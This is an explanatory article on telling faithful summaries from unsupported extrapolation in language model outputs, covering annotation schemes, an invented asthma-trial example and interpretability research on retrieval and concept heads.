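# Distinguishing Faithful Summarisation from Unsupported Extrapolation in Language Model Outputs

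## What does it mean for a summary to stay within its source?

Automatic summarisation uses software to produce a shorter version of a text that keeps its most important content. Large language models (LLMs), programs trained on very large collections of text to continue a given text, can do this without special training for the task. A model may copy a passage from the document, rephrase it, state something it implies, or add material that the document does not support. These often read alike, so readers can only tell them apart by comparing the summary with the document, statement by statement.

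The *source* is the text that a model receives or cites, and against which people judge its output. A *claim* is one checkable statement in the output. A sentence may contain several claims. For example, "George Harrison's first solo album was *Wonderwall Music*, released in November 1968" makes one claim about which album came first and another about its date. A source *supports*, or entails, a claim if the claim must be true whenever the source is true. A summary is *faithful* if its source supports every claim in it. A claim is *factual* if it is true, whether or not it appears in the source. *Unsupported extrapolation* is content that goes beyond what the source supports, such as a wider conclusion or an added cause or detail.

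### An invented example

The following source is invented, as are the drug and the trial:

> In a 12-week trial of 212 adults with mild asthma at three clinics in Norway, those given drug X reported fewer night-time symptoms than those given a placebo. Lung function did not change.

The table lists seven sentences that might appear in a summary of the source. The last column gives the share of each sentence's words that also occur in the source.

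| Kind | Candidate sentence | Relation to the source | Shared words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation | Those given drug X reported fewer night-time symptoms than those given a placebo. | Supported, word for word | 100% |
| Paraphrase | Participants who received drug X described fewer symptoms at night than participants who received a dummy treatment. | Supported, in new words | 41% |
| Deduction | More than 200 people took part. | Supported, by arithmetic | 17% |
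| Outside knowledge | The trial took place in Scandinavia. | Supported only with some geography added | 33% |
| Generalisation | Drug X relieves asthma. | Unsupported | 75% |
| Invented mechanism | Drug X reduced night-time symptoms by calming inflammation in the airways. | Unsupported | 45% |
| Contradiction | Drug X improved lung function. | Contradicted | 80% |

The generalisation is probably the easiest error to miss. It reads like a shorter version of the source, but it leaves out that the asthma was mild, the study lasted twelve weeks, patients reported their own symptoms, and lung function did not change. All of these details could matter to a doctor. The generalisation may still be true, and drug X may in fact calm inflammation, but a reader could not learn either from this source.

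### Faithful but false, true but unfaithful

Suppose the clinics had really enrolled 221 people and a typist swapped two digits in the source. A summary that reports 212 is faithful to the source but false. People who check summaries usually set this problem aside on purpose. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, told their annotators to ignore whether a source was correct or trustworthy, and left that question to a separate check.

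*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of the opposite case. A BBC article reported that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London, and one model's summary referred to the "2016 London mayoral election". The year is correct but isn't in the article, so the detail is true but unfaithful. The same summary also called the candidate "Zac Goldwin" and put him in the Labour Party, and both of those details were false as well as unfaithful. Human writers also add true details that are missing from the source. Rashkin and colleagues found a journalist's summary of a football story that put Blackpool at the bottom of its division, which the article didn't mention. They suspected that the journalist expected sports readers to know the table already.

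Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, put the difference into symbols. Their setting is question answering, where a short reference answer takes the place of the source. Let *R* be the reference and *c* a claim. *R* ⊨ *c* means that the reference gives sufficient evidence for the claim, and *R* ⊨ ¬*c* that it contradicts the claim. An answer then fails in one of two ways:

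- It is unfaithful if it contains at least one claim *c* for which *R* ⊨ *c* does not hold.
- It is factually incorrect if it contains at least one claim *c* for which *R* ⊨ ¬*c*, or which is specific enough to verify and untrue.

A reference can fail to support a claim without contradicting it, so lack of support is a weaker condition than contradiction. If a correct answer adds a true detail that is missing from the reference, it fails a test of support but passes a test of factual accuracy. An error copied from the reference passes the test of support and fails the test of accuracy.

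An answer can pass one of these tests and fail the other. Valjakka and colleagues had a person label 900 answers for factual correctness, 300 from each of three small models, and then had LLM judges (language models prompted to label answers) do the same. When the prompt asked about faithfulness to the reference, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rejected 144 of the 147 Mistral-7B answers that the human had accepted. When the prompt asked about factual correctness, it rejected 40. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 rejected 28 and 24, apparently because it interpreted the first prompt more loosely. References of only a few words make the gap between the tests unusually wide, because almost any elaboration goes beyond them. Still, failures of either test are commonly called "hallucination", and *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) says that published hallucination rates are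 hard to compare because standard terms are lacking.

For a summary, faithfulness is usually the property that people want. Even so, they disagree about how strictly to apply it.

### "According to the source"

The definition of support in terms of what "must be true" is simple to state but hard for human annotators to apply. Rashkin and colleagues proposed a test, Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS), that relies on ordinary linguistic intuition. A statement *s* is attributable to a passage *P* if a "generic hearer" would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, the sentence "According to *P*, *s*".

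The test needs a statement that makes sense on its own, and many do not. If a user asks how old George Harrison was when his first album came out and a system replies "he was 25 years old", nobody can check the reply without knowing who "he" is and what time the reply refers to. Annotators therefore first read the output without the source and decide whether they can understand it, using any earlier conversation to resolve words like "he". They then see the source and judge whether it supports everything in the output. Rashkin and colleagues hid the source at first because annotators who could see it might use it to make sense of an unclear sentence without noticing.

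The instructions are strict about small additions. If a document says the New York subway opened in 1904, a summary that says "late 1904" fails. Wording that misleads or leaves out important context also fails. The instructions allow some reasoning, including arithmetic, so a birth date and a release date are enough to support Harrison's age. More recent instructions set much the same standard. *Averaging Bias* (2026), a paper about human faithfulness labels, prompts an LLM judge to accept a sentence only if the source directly supports or "trivially" entails every factual claim in it, and permits paraphrase.

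Applied to the asthma trial, the test gives clear answers for six of the seven sentences. "According to the source, more than 200 people took part" is fine, and "according to the source, drug X relieves asthma" is not. The exception is the sentence about Scandinavia, which most readers would accept even though it follows from the source only if one also knows that Norway is in Scandinavia. In *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) object to the generic hearer because real annotators know different things. A golf follower knows that "collected his sixth green jacket" means a sixth Masters title, but other readers may not. Ding, Luo and colleagues treat knowledge of the language as part of every document, but not knowledge of the world, and they give sentences that depend on world knowledge a separate label. Under that rule, "dummy treatment" is an acceptable rendering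 of "placebo", and the Scandinavia sentence remains borderline.

### Misrepresenting the source and adding to it

Maynez and colleagues distinguish two kinds of error in unfaithful summaries, which they call intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations. An intrinsic hallucination combines terms from the document wrongly. One system summarised the mayoral article with a sentence about "former London mayor Sadiq Khan". Khan, London and the office of mayor all appear in the article, but it
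describes Khan as Goldsmith's likely rival. An extrinsic hallucination adds something with no basis in the document, such as the first name in "Nigel Goldsmith" or the year 2016. Paraphrases, and anything a reader can infer from the document, count as neither.

In the asthma example, "drug X improved lung function" is an intrinsic error, and the claim that it calms inflammation is extrinsic. The generalisation is harder to classify. Its content all comes from the source, which suggests an intrinsic error, but it overstates the evidence rather than contradicting the source. But an intrinsic error does not have to be a contradiction. Maynez and colleagues classed the description of Goldsmith as a "former London mayoral candidate" as intrinsic because the article did not confirm it.

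Whether an extrinsic addition is a fault depends on the summary's purpose. A good sports report, for example, draws on knowledge of the game. Maynez and colleagues argued that additions are acceptable if they are true and improve the summary, though they noted that researchers had reached no consensus. Few additions by the systems of the time met that standard, since over 90% of the extrinsic ones were wrong.

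Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) revive the argument in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, using newer models that include GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They object that a check against the source alone penalises useful background and fabrication alike, which is unfair to human writers, who more often add context deliberately. On one of their five datasets, where the instructions invited explanations of technical terms, the human-written summaries scored below the models' average when checked against the source alone, but their scores recovered when the check allowed outside knowledge. This is a good reason to record whether an addition is true, but truth does not make an addition faithful, and a reader who wants to know what a particular document contains still needs the check against the source alone.

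### Why resemblance to the source is a poor guide

Faithful sentences don't always look more like their sources than unfaithful ones do. Summarisation research has long distinguished *extractive* methods, which select sentences from the source, from *abstractive* ones, which write new text. LLM summaries can be more or less extractive, and researchers measure this by counting words. *SCURank* (2026), a paper on ranking candidate summaries, uses two such measures. Coverage is the proportion of a summary's words that appear in the source (the last column of the table above), and density is the average length of the unbroken stretches of text they share.

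Models differ a good deal in how much they reword their source. *Not too long do read* (2025) counted the word sequences in very short summaries of scientific abstracts that did not occur in the abstracts. Llama 4 and gpt-oss reworded the most of the models tested, Gemma 3 and DeepSeek-R1 copied more, and human researchers reworded more than any model.

Copying does offer some protection. When Rashkin and colleagues applied their test to summaries of news articles, 99.4% of the understandable summaries from an extractive system passed, compared with 87.2% from an abstractive one. Only 54.1% of the journalists' own highlights passed, for the reason the Blackpool case suggests.

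Yet a summary made entirely of quotations can still mislead. In *Extractive is not Faithful*, Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022) had annotators examine 1,600 summaries from 16 extractive systems, and they found a problem in 30%. In one source article, the first sentence was about most climbers failing to reach the top of Everest, the second was about the rubbish they leave behind, and the third began "That's why" and described an Indian army team's plan to collect it. One system dropped the second sentence, so its summary implied that the team planned the clean-up because climbers fail to reach the top.

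This figure conflicts less with the 99.4% than it seems to. Only about 5% of the summaries contained an error of that sort, where the joined sentences assert something the source does not support. Most of the other problems were dangling words such as "he" or "but", which the AIS procedure can remove at its first step. A further 4.9% of the summaries misled through what they selected or emphasised. The quotation about drug X could mislead in the same way if a summary printed it without the sentence on lung function. Each claim in that summary would be faithful, but annotators following the AIS instructions could reject the summary for missing context.

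Distance from the source is no better as a sign of error. In the table, the contradiction shares 80% of its words with the source, while the legitimate deduction shares 17%. The invented mechanism has a slightly higher overlap than the paraphrase. No cut-off for word overlap separates the supported sentences from the rest.

Real data show the same pattern on a larger scale. *Beyond Binary Detection* (Chen, Zhu and Wang, 2026) compared 15,443 pairs of faithful and hallucinated answers to questions about company filings, and measured how many of each answer's three-word sequences occurred in the filing. The median was 0.545 for faithful answers and 0.338 for hallucinated ones, so overlap helps distinguish them somewhat. But the faithful answers fell into two groups, with a quarter scoring above 0.908, close to verbatim, and another quarter below 0.150, lower than most of the hallucinated answers.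 A low score could therefore mean either a free paraphrase or a fabrication. The hallucinated answers fell between the two groups because they were mostly faithful text with something altered or inserted.

Comparing meanings instead of words helps only up to a point. Software can turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts on similar subjects lie close together. *The Semantic Illusion* (2025) reports that scores based on embeddings completely separated faithful from hallucinated answers on one test set. On another, HaluEval, the two groups overlapped so much that no threshold could catch most of the errors without also rejecting many good answers. The hallucinated answers in HaluEval matched the faithful ones in topic and style but differed in a detail. "Drug X improved lung function" is this kind of error, because it has the right subject and nearly the right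 words, but its verb makes it unfaithful to the source.

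## How does a model look up a passage, and how does it restate one?

The wording of a sentence doesn't reliably show whether it is faithful, so researchers have also looked for a difference inside the models. They have found that copying and restating rely on partly separate components, at least in small open models doing short tasks. *Lookup* means finding a particular passage in the supplied text and copying it, while restating means keeping a passage's meaning but changing its words. In both cases the source competes with the model's *stored knowledge*, which is what it learned in training and can state without the source.

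Most of this research concerns attention heads. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. A stack of layers updates these vectors, and the model uses the last token's final vector to give every possible next token a probability. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. For each token *i*, a head gives a weight α to every token *s* up to that point, with the weights adding up to 1. It then adds the following to the vector of token *i*:

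head output at *i* = Σₛ α(*i*, *s*) · *v*(*s*) · *W*

Here *v*(*s*) is information the head reads from token *s*, and *W* is a grid of numbers, fixed in training, that turns it into a change to the vector at *i*. A head "attends" to the tokens with the largest weights. Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model used in several of these experiments, has 1,024 heads. Its layers also contain feed-forward blocks, which work on one token at a time and probably store much of the model's knowledge.

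### Retrieval heads

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, looked for the heads that perform lookup. They hid a short sentence, the "needle", in a long and unrelated text, and asked a question that only the needle answered. One needle recommended eating a sandwich in Dolores Park as the best thing to do in San Francisco. While the model wrote its answer, Wu and colleagues counted a head as copying a token if the head attended most to a token in the needle and the model then wrote that same token. They defined each head's score as the share of the needle that it copied:

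retrieval score = |*g* ∩ *k*| / |*k*|

where *k* is the set of tokens in the needle and *g* is the set of tokens that the head copied. A head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9.

Each model was run on about 600 of these tests, with texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens. Any head with an average score above 0.1 counted as a retrieval head. In models from the Llama 2, Mistral, Yi and Qwen1.5 families, only about 3% to 6% of heads qualified, and between 45% and 73% scored zero. Further training for long documents or for chat hardly changed which heads qualified.

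A high score shows only that a head attended to the right token when the model wrote it. To test whether the heads caused the copying, Wu and colleagues masked them by setting their output to zero. With 50 heads masked, about 5% of the total, every model scored below 50 out of 100 on the needle test. Masking 50 random heads lowered scores much less. When only the strongest retrieval heads were masked, models tended to give part of the answer, such as the sandwich without the park. When more were masked, models made up fluent answers, such as a version of Llama 2 recommending a trip to the beach.

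The same dependence appeared in a more practical task, where Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 answered questions about news articles too recent for its training data. Masking retrieval heads cut its F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct answer, by 9.2% and 23.1%. But masking barely changed the model's results on tests of general knowledge and mathematics when it answered immediately, presumably because it was using stored knowledge. When it wrote out its reasoning first, masking lowered its scores because the model lost track of details in the question.

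A model can also answer correctly from stored knowledge when its lookup fails. Gema, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *DeCoRe*, gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct questions along with a document containing the answer, and masked the model's ten strongest retrieval heads. Accuracy fell from 69.7% to 64.3%. They then replaced the true answer in the documents with a different name, so that the model could succeed only by reading. The same masking then cut accuracy from 60.6% to 42.9%, while masking ten random heads made almost no difference. Some of the correct answers in the first test therefore probably came from memory, and a user who saw only those answers could not have told.

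### Finding a passage without copying it

Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, applied the copying test for retrieval heads separately to every token the model wrote. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 13 heads on average copied at each step, but 238 of the 1,024 did so at least once, and the active set changed a good deal from one token to the next. Masking the heads active at each step did far more harm than masking the same number from a fixed list. This is partly guaranteed, because that masking removes exactly the heads that were attending to the right token. Still, the results show that the ability to copy is spread across more heads than a list of the top 20 or 50 suggests.

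A literal copying test is also likely to miss heads that find information for the model to reword. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, ranked heads without requiring any copying. They measured each head's attention from the words of a question to the passages in a long document that held the answer. Seventy realistic examples were enough to produce a ranking. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, only eight of the top 32 heads were also among the top 32 by Wu and colleagues' measure. Masking the new set made the model fail the needle test almost completely, while masking the old set did much less damage, even though the old set was chosen using needle tests. One plausible explanation is that finding a passage and copying it are separate steps, and that copying fails if the model doesn't find the passage.

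Attention alone can't show what a head contributes, however. *Logit-contribution scoring*, a method from *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026), therefore measures how far a head's output raises the score of the answer. If *u* is the direction in which a vector must move to make the answer more likely, the contribution from token *s* is

φ = *u* · (α · *W* · *v*(*s*))

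The paper illustrates this with two heads that both attend to the words "Eiffel Tower" when the correct answer is the name "Yuki". One of them gives those words 30% of its attention but barely raises the probability of "Yuki". The method is meant for questions that share few or no words with the passage, so the model must work out the answer from the passage's meaning. Such questions are closer to paraphrase than the original needle test is.

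### Copying words and copying meanings

The clearest evidence that copying and restating differ comes from research on *induction heads*, which continue repeated patterns. If a text contains "waxwing", a model may split the word into the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing". When "w" appears again, an induction head attends to the earlier "ax" and makes it more likely to come next. Induction heads and retrieval heads have overlapping functions, but *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) distinguishes them by what triggers them. An induction head responds to local repetition, while a retrieval head responds to a question by fetching the distant text needed to answer it.

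*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) argues that models have two kinds of induction head. *Token heads* copy one token at a time, whether or not the tokens mean anything. *Concept heads* carry the meaning of a whole word. The idea comes from the psychology of reading, which describes one route from letters to sounds and another from whole words to meanings. One patient with damage to the first route read CANARY as "parrot" and COLLEGE as "school".

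To find concept heads, Feucht and colleagues used *patching*, which moves part of a model's internal activity from one run to another:

1. They wrote a line of random tokens that ended with a word such as "waxwing". On the next line they repeated the random tokens and stopped after "w", so that the model had a word to finish copying.
2. They made a second prompt by replacing everything on the first line with other random tokens, which left nothing to copy.
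3. They ran the model on the first prompt and recorded each head's output at the token just before the final "w".
4. They ran it on the second prompt, but swapped in the recorded output of one head at the same position.
5. They measured how much the swap raised the probability of "ax" after the "w".

The next token at the patched position is "w", so a head that copies single tokens should have little effect on "ax". If "ax" becomes more likely, the head was probably carrying the whole word. A head's concept score is the average increase over 1,024 names and other terms:

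concept score = average of [*P*(second token | patched) − *P*(second token | unpatched)]

For token heads, the procedure used random tokens in place of words and measured the probability of the very next token.

The two rankings had little in common. Token heads attended to the next token to be copied, and concept heads attended to the last token of the next word. For example, when Llama-2-7B was about to copy "windowpane", its concept heads attended to the final "ane". Earlier research had found that models tend to gather a word's meaning at its last token. Single heads had small effects, though. Even the strongest concept head in Llama-2-7B raised the probability of the second token by only about 0.001 on average.

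Disabling heads in groups gave stronger evidence. Feucht and colleagues replaced the outputs of the top-ranked heads with their average outputs on ordinary documents, so the heads no longer responded to the input. They then gave the model a list of ten items and had it complete a matching list of translations, synonyms or exact copies. The table shows the results for Llama-2-7B.

| Task | Token heads disabled | Concept heads disabled |
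|---|---|---|
| Copy nonsense tokens | Fails | Little change |
| Copy English words | Little change | Little change |
| Give translations, synonyms or antonyms | Little change | Large drop |

The model could still copy English words under both treatments because it could use either route. Llama-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B behaved similarly, though their routes overlapped somewhat. In Pythia-6.9B, disabling token heads also made the model worse at translation and synonyms. Feucht and colleagues were not sure why, but noted that Pythia had much less training than the others and may not have fully separated the two functions.

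A further experiment supports the claim that concept heads carry meanings. Feucht and colleagues took the outputs of 80 concept heads while Llama-2-7B was translating a word from Spanish to Italian, and patched them into a run that was translating a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model tended to produce the Spanish word's meaning in Chinese. Patching a different set of heads changed the output language but not the meaning. So a model that writes "dummy treatment" for "placebo" in the asthma example may well be relying on concept heads, though nobody has tested that case.

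### When the route for exact copying fails

Disabling the top 32 token heads made models paraphrase sentences that they would otherwise have copied. In the main demonstration, the models had twice seen a sentence beginning "I have reread, not without pleasure, my comments to his lines". An intact Llama-2-7B repeated it exactly. With 32 token heads disabled, it wrote "I have reread my comments on his lines" and reordered the rest. With too many heads disabled, models stopped copying altogether.

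These paraphrases varied in faithfulness. Llama-2-7B kept most of the meaning but left out the mention of pleasure. OLMo-2-7B began "I have read his lines again", which has the narrator rereading the poet's lines instead of the comments on them. Pythia-6.9B added "I have found myself to be in agreement with them", which nothing in the original supports. Pythia stayed much closer to the original when Feucht and colleagues disabled only 16 of its token heads and supplied more of the opening. The models also had to copy a short piece of Python code, and only Llama-3-8B produced a rewritten version that did the same thing as the original.

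A model without its token heads can produce a legitimate paraphrase, a distortion or an unsupported addition, so the experiment does not separate faithful text from unfaithful text. Feucht and colleagues gave only a few illustrative outputs and did not measure how often each kind occurred. Intact token heads do not guarantee faithfulness either, since even exact quotations can mislead.

Concept heads can also bring in associations that the source contradicts. Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026) studied ten models in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*. The models had 1 to 72 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The test texts introduced a technician who used "they", usually mentioned someone else who used another pronoun, and ended with a sentence where the model had to refer to the technician again. A model could go wrong by repeating the most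 recent pronoun or by using "he", the stereotypical pronoun for a technician.

Trinley and colleagues found that the token-level route carried the most recent pronoun. The concept-level route carried both the pairing of "technician" with "they" and the stereotyped pairing with "he". They predicted 91% to 99.5% of the models' choices by combining these three influences. A model may therefore restate a passage at the level of meaning and still get a detail wrong, because some of that meaning comes from its training data.

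### Choosing between the source and stored knowledge

In *To Copy or Not to Copy*, Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026) tried to control whether three models (Gemma2-2B, T5Gemma-2B and OLMo-2-0425-1B) answer from the supplied text or from memory. For each of several thousand facts, they had another model write two sentences containing the same false answer. For the fact that Elkhorn Ridge is in Antarctica, one sentence placed the ridge in the Americas, and the other mentioned the Americas in an unrelated statement about gardening.

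Models tend to copy the false answer from the first sort of sentence and ignore it in the second. Farahani and colleagues recorded the models' internal vectors at the false answer, averaged them for each sort of sentence, and subtracted one average from the other:

*v* = μ(irrelevant) − μ(relevant)

They then added a multiple of this difference to the model's vectors as it answered new questions:

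*h*′ = *h* + α*v*

In this formula, α sets the strength and direction of the push and is not an attention weight. A positive α makes the model treat the supplied sentence as irrelevant, so it should answer from memory, while a negative α makes the model treat the sentence as relevant, so it should copy from it.

Both interventions partly worked. When given misleading but relevant text, the models almost never gave the true answer, but setting α to +30 raised the share of true answers to as much as 66% for Gemma2-2B on PopQA, a set of factual questions. When given vague text that it would normally ignore, the same model copied the false answer up to 34% of the time with α set to −3. The effects were much weaker in the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model, where the figures were 25% and 15%.

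Farahani and colleagues conclude that copying is easier to induce than recall, although the recall figures are higher. They call copying easier because it needed a push only a tenth as strong, caused little loss of fluency, and could start from the question's subject, the false answer or the last token of the prompt. Recall required a strong push at the false answer itself and made the model's text noticeably less fluent.

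Their explanation is that copying only requires the model to strengthen its attention to an answer already in the prompt. To restore recall, the intervention has to block attention to that answer before its influence spreads, which has already happened by the last token. When the intervention succeeded, attention to the false answer fell sharply, attention to the subject of the question rose, and the true answer became more likely than the false one.

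Part of this asymmetry may come from the prompt, which told the models to copy an answer from the text if there was one and to use their own knowledge only if the text gave no clear answer. Farahani and colleagues acknowledge that this could have shaped the result. The answers were also only a few words long, whereas a summary requires many such choices, and the source may settle only some of them.

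Research on longer answers suggests that a model can register the source without following it. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination*, compared prompts that differed only in the content of the evidence. They tested Qwen, Mistral and Llama models on examples from RAGTruth, a collection of model outputs based on supplied documents. When they took the difference between the model's internal states on two such prompts and injected it into a run with the altered evidence, the original behaviour returned in 81% of cases on average. A difference from mismatched evidence restored it in only 21%. The models had evidently encoded the evidence in a form they could use.

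That did not ensure that the evidence determined the output. For an answer *y* to a question *x*, Chen and colleagues measured the influence of evidence *C* by comparing it with altered evidence *C*′:

Φ(*y*) = log *P*(*y* | *C*, *x*) − log *P*(*y* | *C*′, *x*)

This total is a sum over all the tokens in the answer, and many heads contribute to each token. The evidence has a substantial effect only if those contributions are large enough and mostly push in the same direction. A limited number of key tokens mattered most, such as those that set a factual value or decided what to mention next. When a model went wrong at one of these tokens, strengthening the contribution from the evidence could reverse the choice. An unsupported claim therefore doesn't prove that the model failed to find the right passage.

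### What happens when a model summarises?

Repeating a sentence or answering a short question is much simpler than summarising a document, which also involves choosing what to include and combining distant passages. The earliest of a few experiments on summarisation itself, *Attention Head Masking for Inference Time Content Selection in Abstractive Summarization* (2021), used masking to steer attention heads towards the content that belonged in the summary. Selection improved most when masking was applied to 15 of the 16 heads in the top layer together, which suggests that many heads share this task.

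*Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-like Models on Summarization Tasks* (Mishra, 2025) compares GPT-2, a very small model by current standards, before and after training on news summaries. Attention became more concentrated in 62% of the heads. Mishra identified a "summarization circuit" in layers 2, 3 and 5, and found that adjusting only those layers worked better than a standard method of light retraining. But by another measure in the paper, the largest changes were in layers 5 to 8, and Mishra did not disable any heads to test whether summarisation depended on them. The results therefore show more about where training changed the model than about how the model summarises.

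Gema and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct summarise 1,000 BBC articles from XSum, a dataset of one-sentence news summaries, while they masked (disabled) increasing numbers of its retrieval heads. They scored the summaries with factKB, an automatic measure of factual consistency, and ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a human-written summary.

| Heads masked | factKB, retrieval heads | factKB, random heads | ROUGE-L, retrieval heads |
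|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.6 | 47.6 | 19.9 |
| 10 | 36.6 | 44.5 ± 4.9 | 20.5 |
| 50 | 26.0 | 32.3 ± 14.7 | 20.1 |

The consistency score almost halved while ROUGE-L stayed the same, so the summaries apparently became less faithful without looking less like the human ones. The result for ten heads is more informative than the result for 50, where masking random heads did nearly as much damage on average and the effect varied so widely that the retrieval heads no longer stand out. Masking that many heads may damage the model in general. *Improving Contextual Faithfulness of Large Language Models via Retrieval Heads-Induced Optimization* (2025) provides similar evidence. It describes masking heads in Llama-2-7B to generate unfaithful answers as training examples of what to avoid. Masking 100 heads gave more useful examples than masking 50, but masking 150 gave worse ones, possibly because the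 text became less coherent.

Gema and colleagues also used the damaged model to improve the intact one. At each step, their method favours tokens that the intact model rates more highly than the masked model does:

score = (1 + α) · log *P*(intact) − α · log *P*(masked)

Here α rises when the intact model is less certain about the next token. This raised the factKB score from 47.6 to 66.1. An existing method that compares the model with and without the document scored about the same, 67.2. So the gain may come from giving the document more influence in general, and doesn't show that retrieval heads have a special role in summarising.

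It remains unclear whether the faithful paraphrases and unsupported additions in a model's summaries come from different parts of the model or from the same parts working with different information. FactKB, an automatic score, can't distinguish between copying a passage, rewording it and drawing a valid inference from it. Most of the detailed experiments on heads also used models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, because they require access to a model's internals, which the leading companies rarely give outsiders. Researchers could test the question more directly by disabling token heads and concept heads separately while a model summarises, and having people check each claim against the source.

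## Where does permissible inference end?

Checking a summary's claims against its source works only if annotators agree on what counts as support, and careful readers often disagree. In *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025), annotators rechecked 1,749 items from collections used to test fact-checking software. They found 117 (6.7%) mislabelled and judged another 159 (9.1%) ambiguous. The ambiguous items call for a more precise rule about what counts as support. Ding and colleagues wrote one for summaries and used it to build the VeriGray dataset.

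### A separate label for outside knowledge

Let *D* be the source document, *s* a sentence in the summary, and *E* knowledge of the world, as distinct from knowledge of the language. Here ⊨ means "logically implies". The main labels are:

- **Explicitly supported:** *D* ⊨ *s*, and every event, relation or state in *s* has an equivalent in *D*.
- **Implicitly supported:** *D* ⊨ *s*, but something in *s* has no equivalent in *D*.
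- **Contradicting:** *D* ⊨ ¬*s*.
- **Out-dependent:** *D* ⊭ *s*, but *D* ∪ *E* ⊨ *s*.
- **Fabricated:** *D* ⊭ *s*, *D* ⊭ ¬*s*, and *D* ∪ *E* ⊭ *s*.
- **Ambiguous:** the sentence or the document has several plausible readings, and they lead to different labels.

Sentences with nothing to check, such as an offer to tell the user more, get the label "no-fact".

The golf example shows how an annotator applies these conditions. An article mentions Jack Nicklaus earning his sixth green jacket in 1986, and a model's summary says that he won the Masters Tournament six times. The article doesn't contradict this sentence, but it doesn't imply it by itself, because it doesn't explain what a green jacket is. The annotator learns from another source that the winner of the Masters receives a green jacket. With that fact added, the summary's sentence follows from the article, so it is out-dependent.

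A golf follower might reply that "green jacket" means a Masters title, in which case the fact belongs to the language and the article supports the sentence after all. People can therefore still disagree when applying the scheme, but about the narrower question of whether a particular fact belongs to the language or to the world.

Applied to the invented asthma trial, the scheme gives these labels:

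| Candidate sentence | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Those given drug X reported fewer night-time symptoms than those given a placebo. | Explicitly supported | The source has the same words |
| Participants who received drug X described fewer symptoms at night than participants who received a dummy treatment. | Explicitly supported | Only the vocabulary differs |
| More than 200 people took part. | Implicitly supported | It follows from the figure of 212 |
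| The trial took place in Scandinavia. | Out-dependent | It needs the fact that Norway is in Scandinavia |
| Drug X relieves asthma. | Fabricated | Neither the source nor outside knowledge establishes it |
| Drug X reduced night-time symptoms by calming inflammation in the airways. | Fabricated | Neither the source nor outside knowledge establishes it |
| Drug X improved lung function. | Contradicting | The source reports no change |

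The two "fabricated" labels depend on the drug being invented. If drug X were real and larger trials had shown that it relieves asthma, "drug X relieves asthma" would become out-dependent, even though this source would support it no better. The condition *D* ∪ *E* ⊨ *s* doesn't require *D* to contribute anything. The out-dependent label therefore covers both a short inference from the source, such as from Norway to Scandinavia, and a true statement that the source has no bearing on. Someone checking whether a small trial justifies a broad conclusion would want to distinguish the two.

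Ambiguity usually comes from grammar. One summary in VeriGray says that a chemical plant "was relocated from Xiamen due to pollution concerns and protests in 2007". The article dates the protests, but not the relocation, to 2007. The sentence is supported if "in 2007" refers to the protests and fabricated if it refers to the relocation.

### How often the disputed cases arise

Ding and colleagues took their documents and existing summaries from FaithBench, an earlier dataset, but discarded its labels. They added new summaries by GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-8B, for a total of 412 summaries with 2,044 sentences. Two graduate students who had published on trustworthy AI labelled the sentences, with one reviewing the other's work. They had to cite a reliable web page for each out-dependent sentence, and give evidence from the document and explain their reasoning for each unfaithful one. Five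 LLM judges then labelled every sentence outside the out-dependent and ambiguous classes, and the students rechecked any label that a judge disagreed with.

About 74% of the sentences were faithful (61% were explicitly supported and 13% implicitly). About 15% were unfaithful, and most of these were fabrications rather than contradictions. Another 9% were out-dependent, and fewer than 1% were ambiguous.

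Unfaithful sentences made up 3% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's output, 6% of GPT-5's and 32% of Qwen3-8B's. Another 16% of GPT-5's sentences were out-dependent or ambiguous, the highest share of any model, tied with DeepSeek-V3. About 6% of GPT-5's sentences would therefore fail a standard that accepts true additions, and about 22% would fail one that rejects every doubtful sentence. These rates are probably higher than for ordinary documents, because FaithBench was built from passages on whose summaries automatic detectors had disagreed.

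One of the annotation rules is looser than the formal definitions. If a document quotes a named source, the summary may state the content of the quotation as fact. Only claims from anonymous sources have to keep their uncertainty. If the asthma report had quoted a named researcher as saying that drug X relieves asthma, it would strictly imply only that the researcher said so, but a summary could state that the drug relieves asthma. Ding and colleagues based the rule on the way people read academic papers, where it is reasonable. It is riskier for news, where named people often say things that are false.

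### Additions that readers welcome

*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines the disputed cases by how people respond to them. An addition is "benign" if it is clearly a hallucination but common sense, logic or world knowledge supports it, so that a reader finds it acceptable or even welcome. Changing "President Biden" to "Joe Biden" is benign. An addition is "questionable" if people would disagree about whether it is a hallucination, as with rounding a delay of 2 hours 45 minutes to "almost 3 hours". Any other departure from the source is "unwanted".

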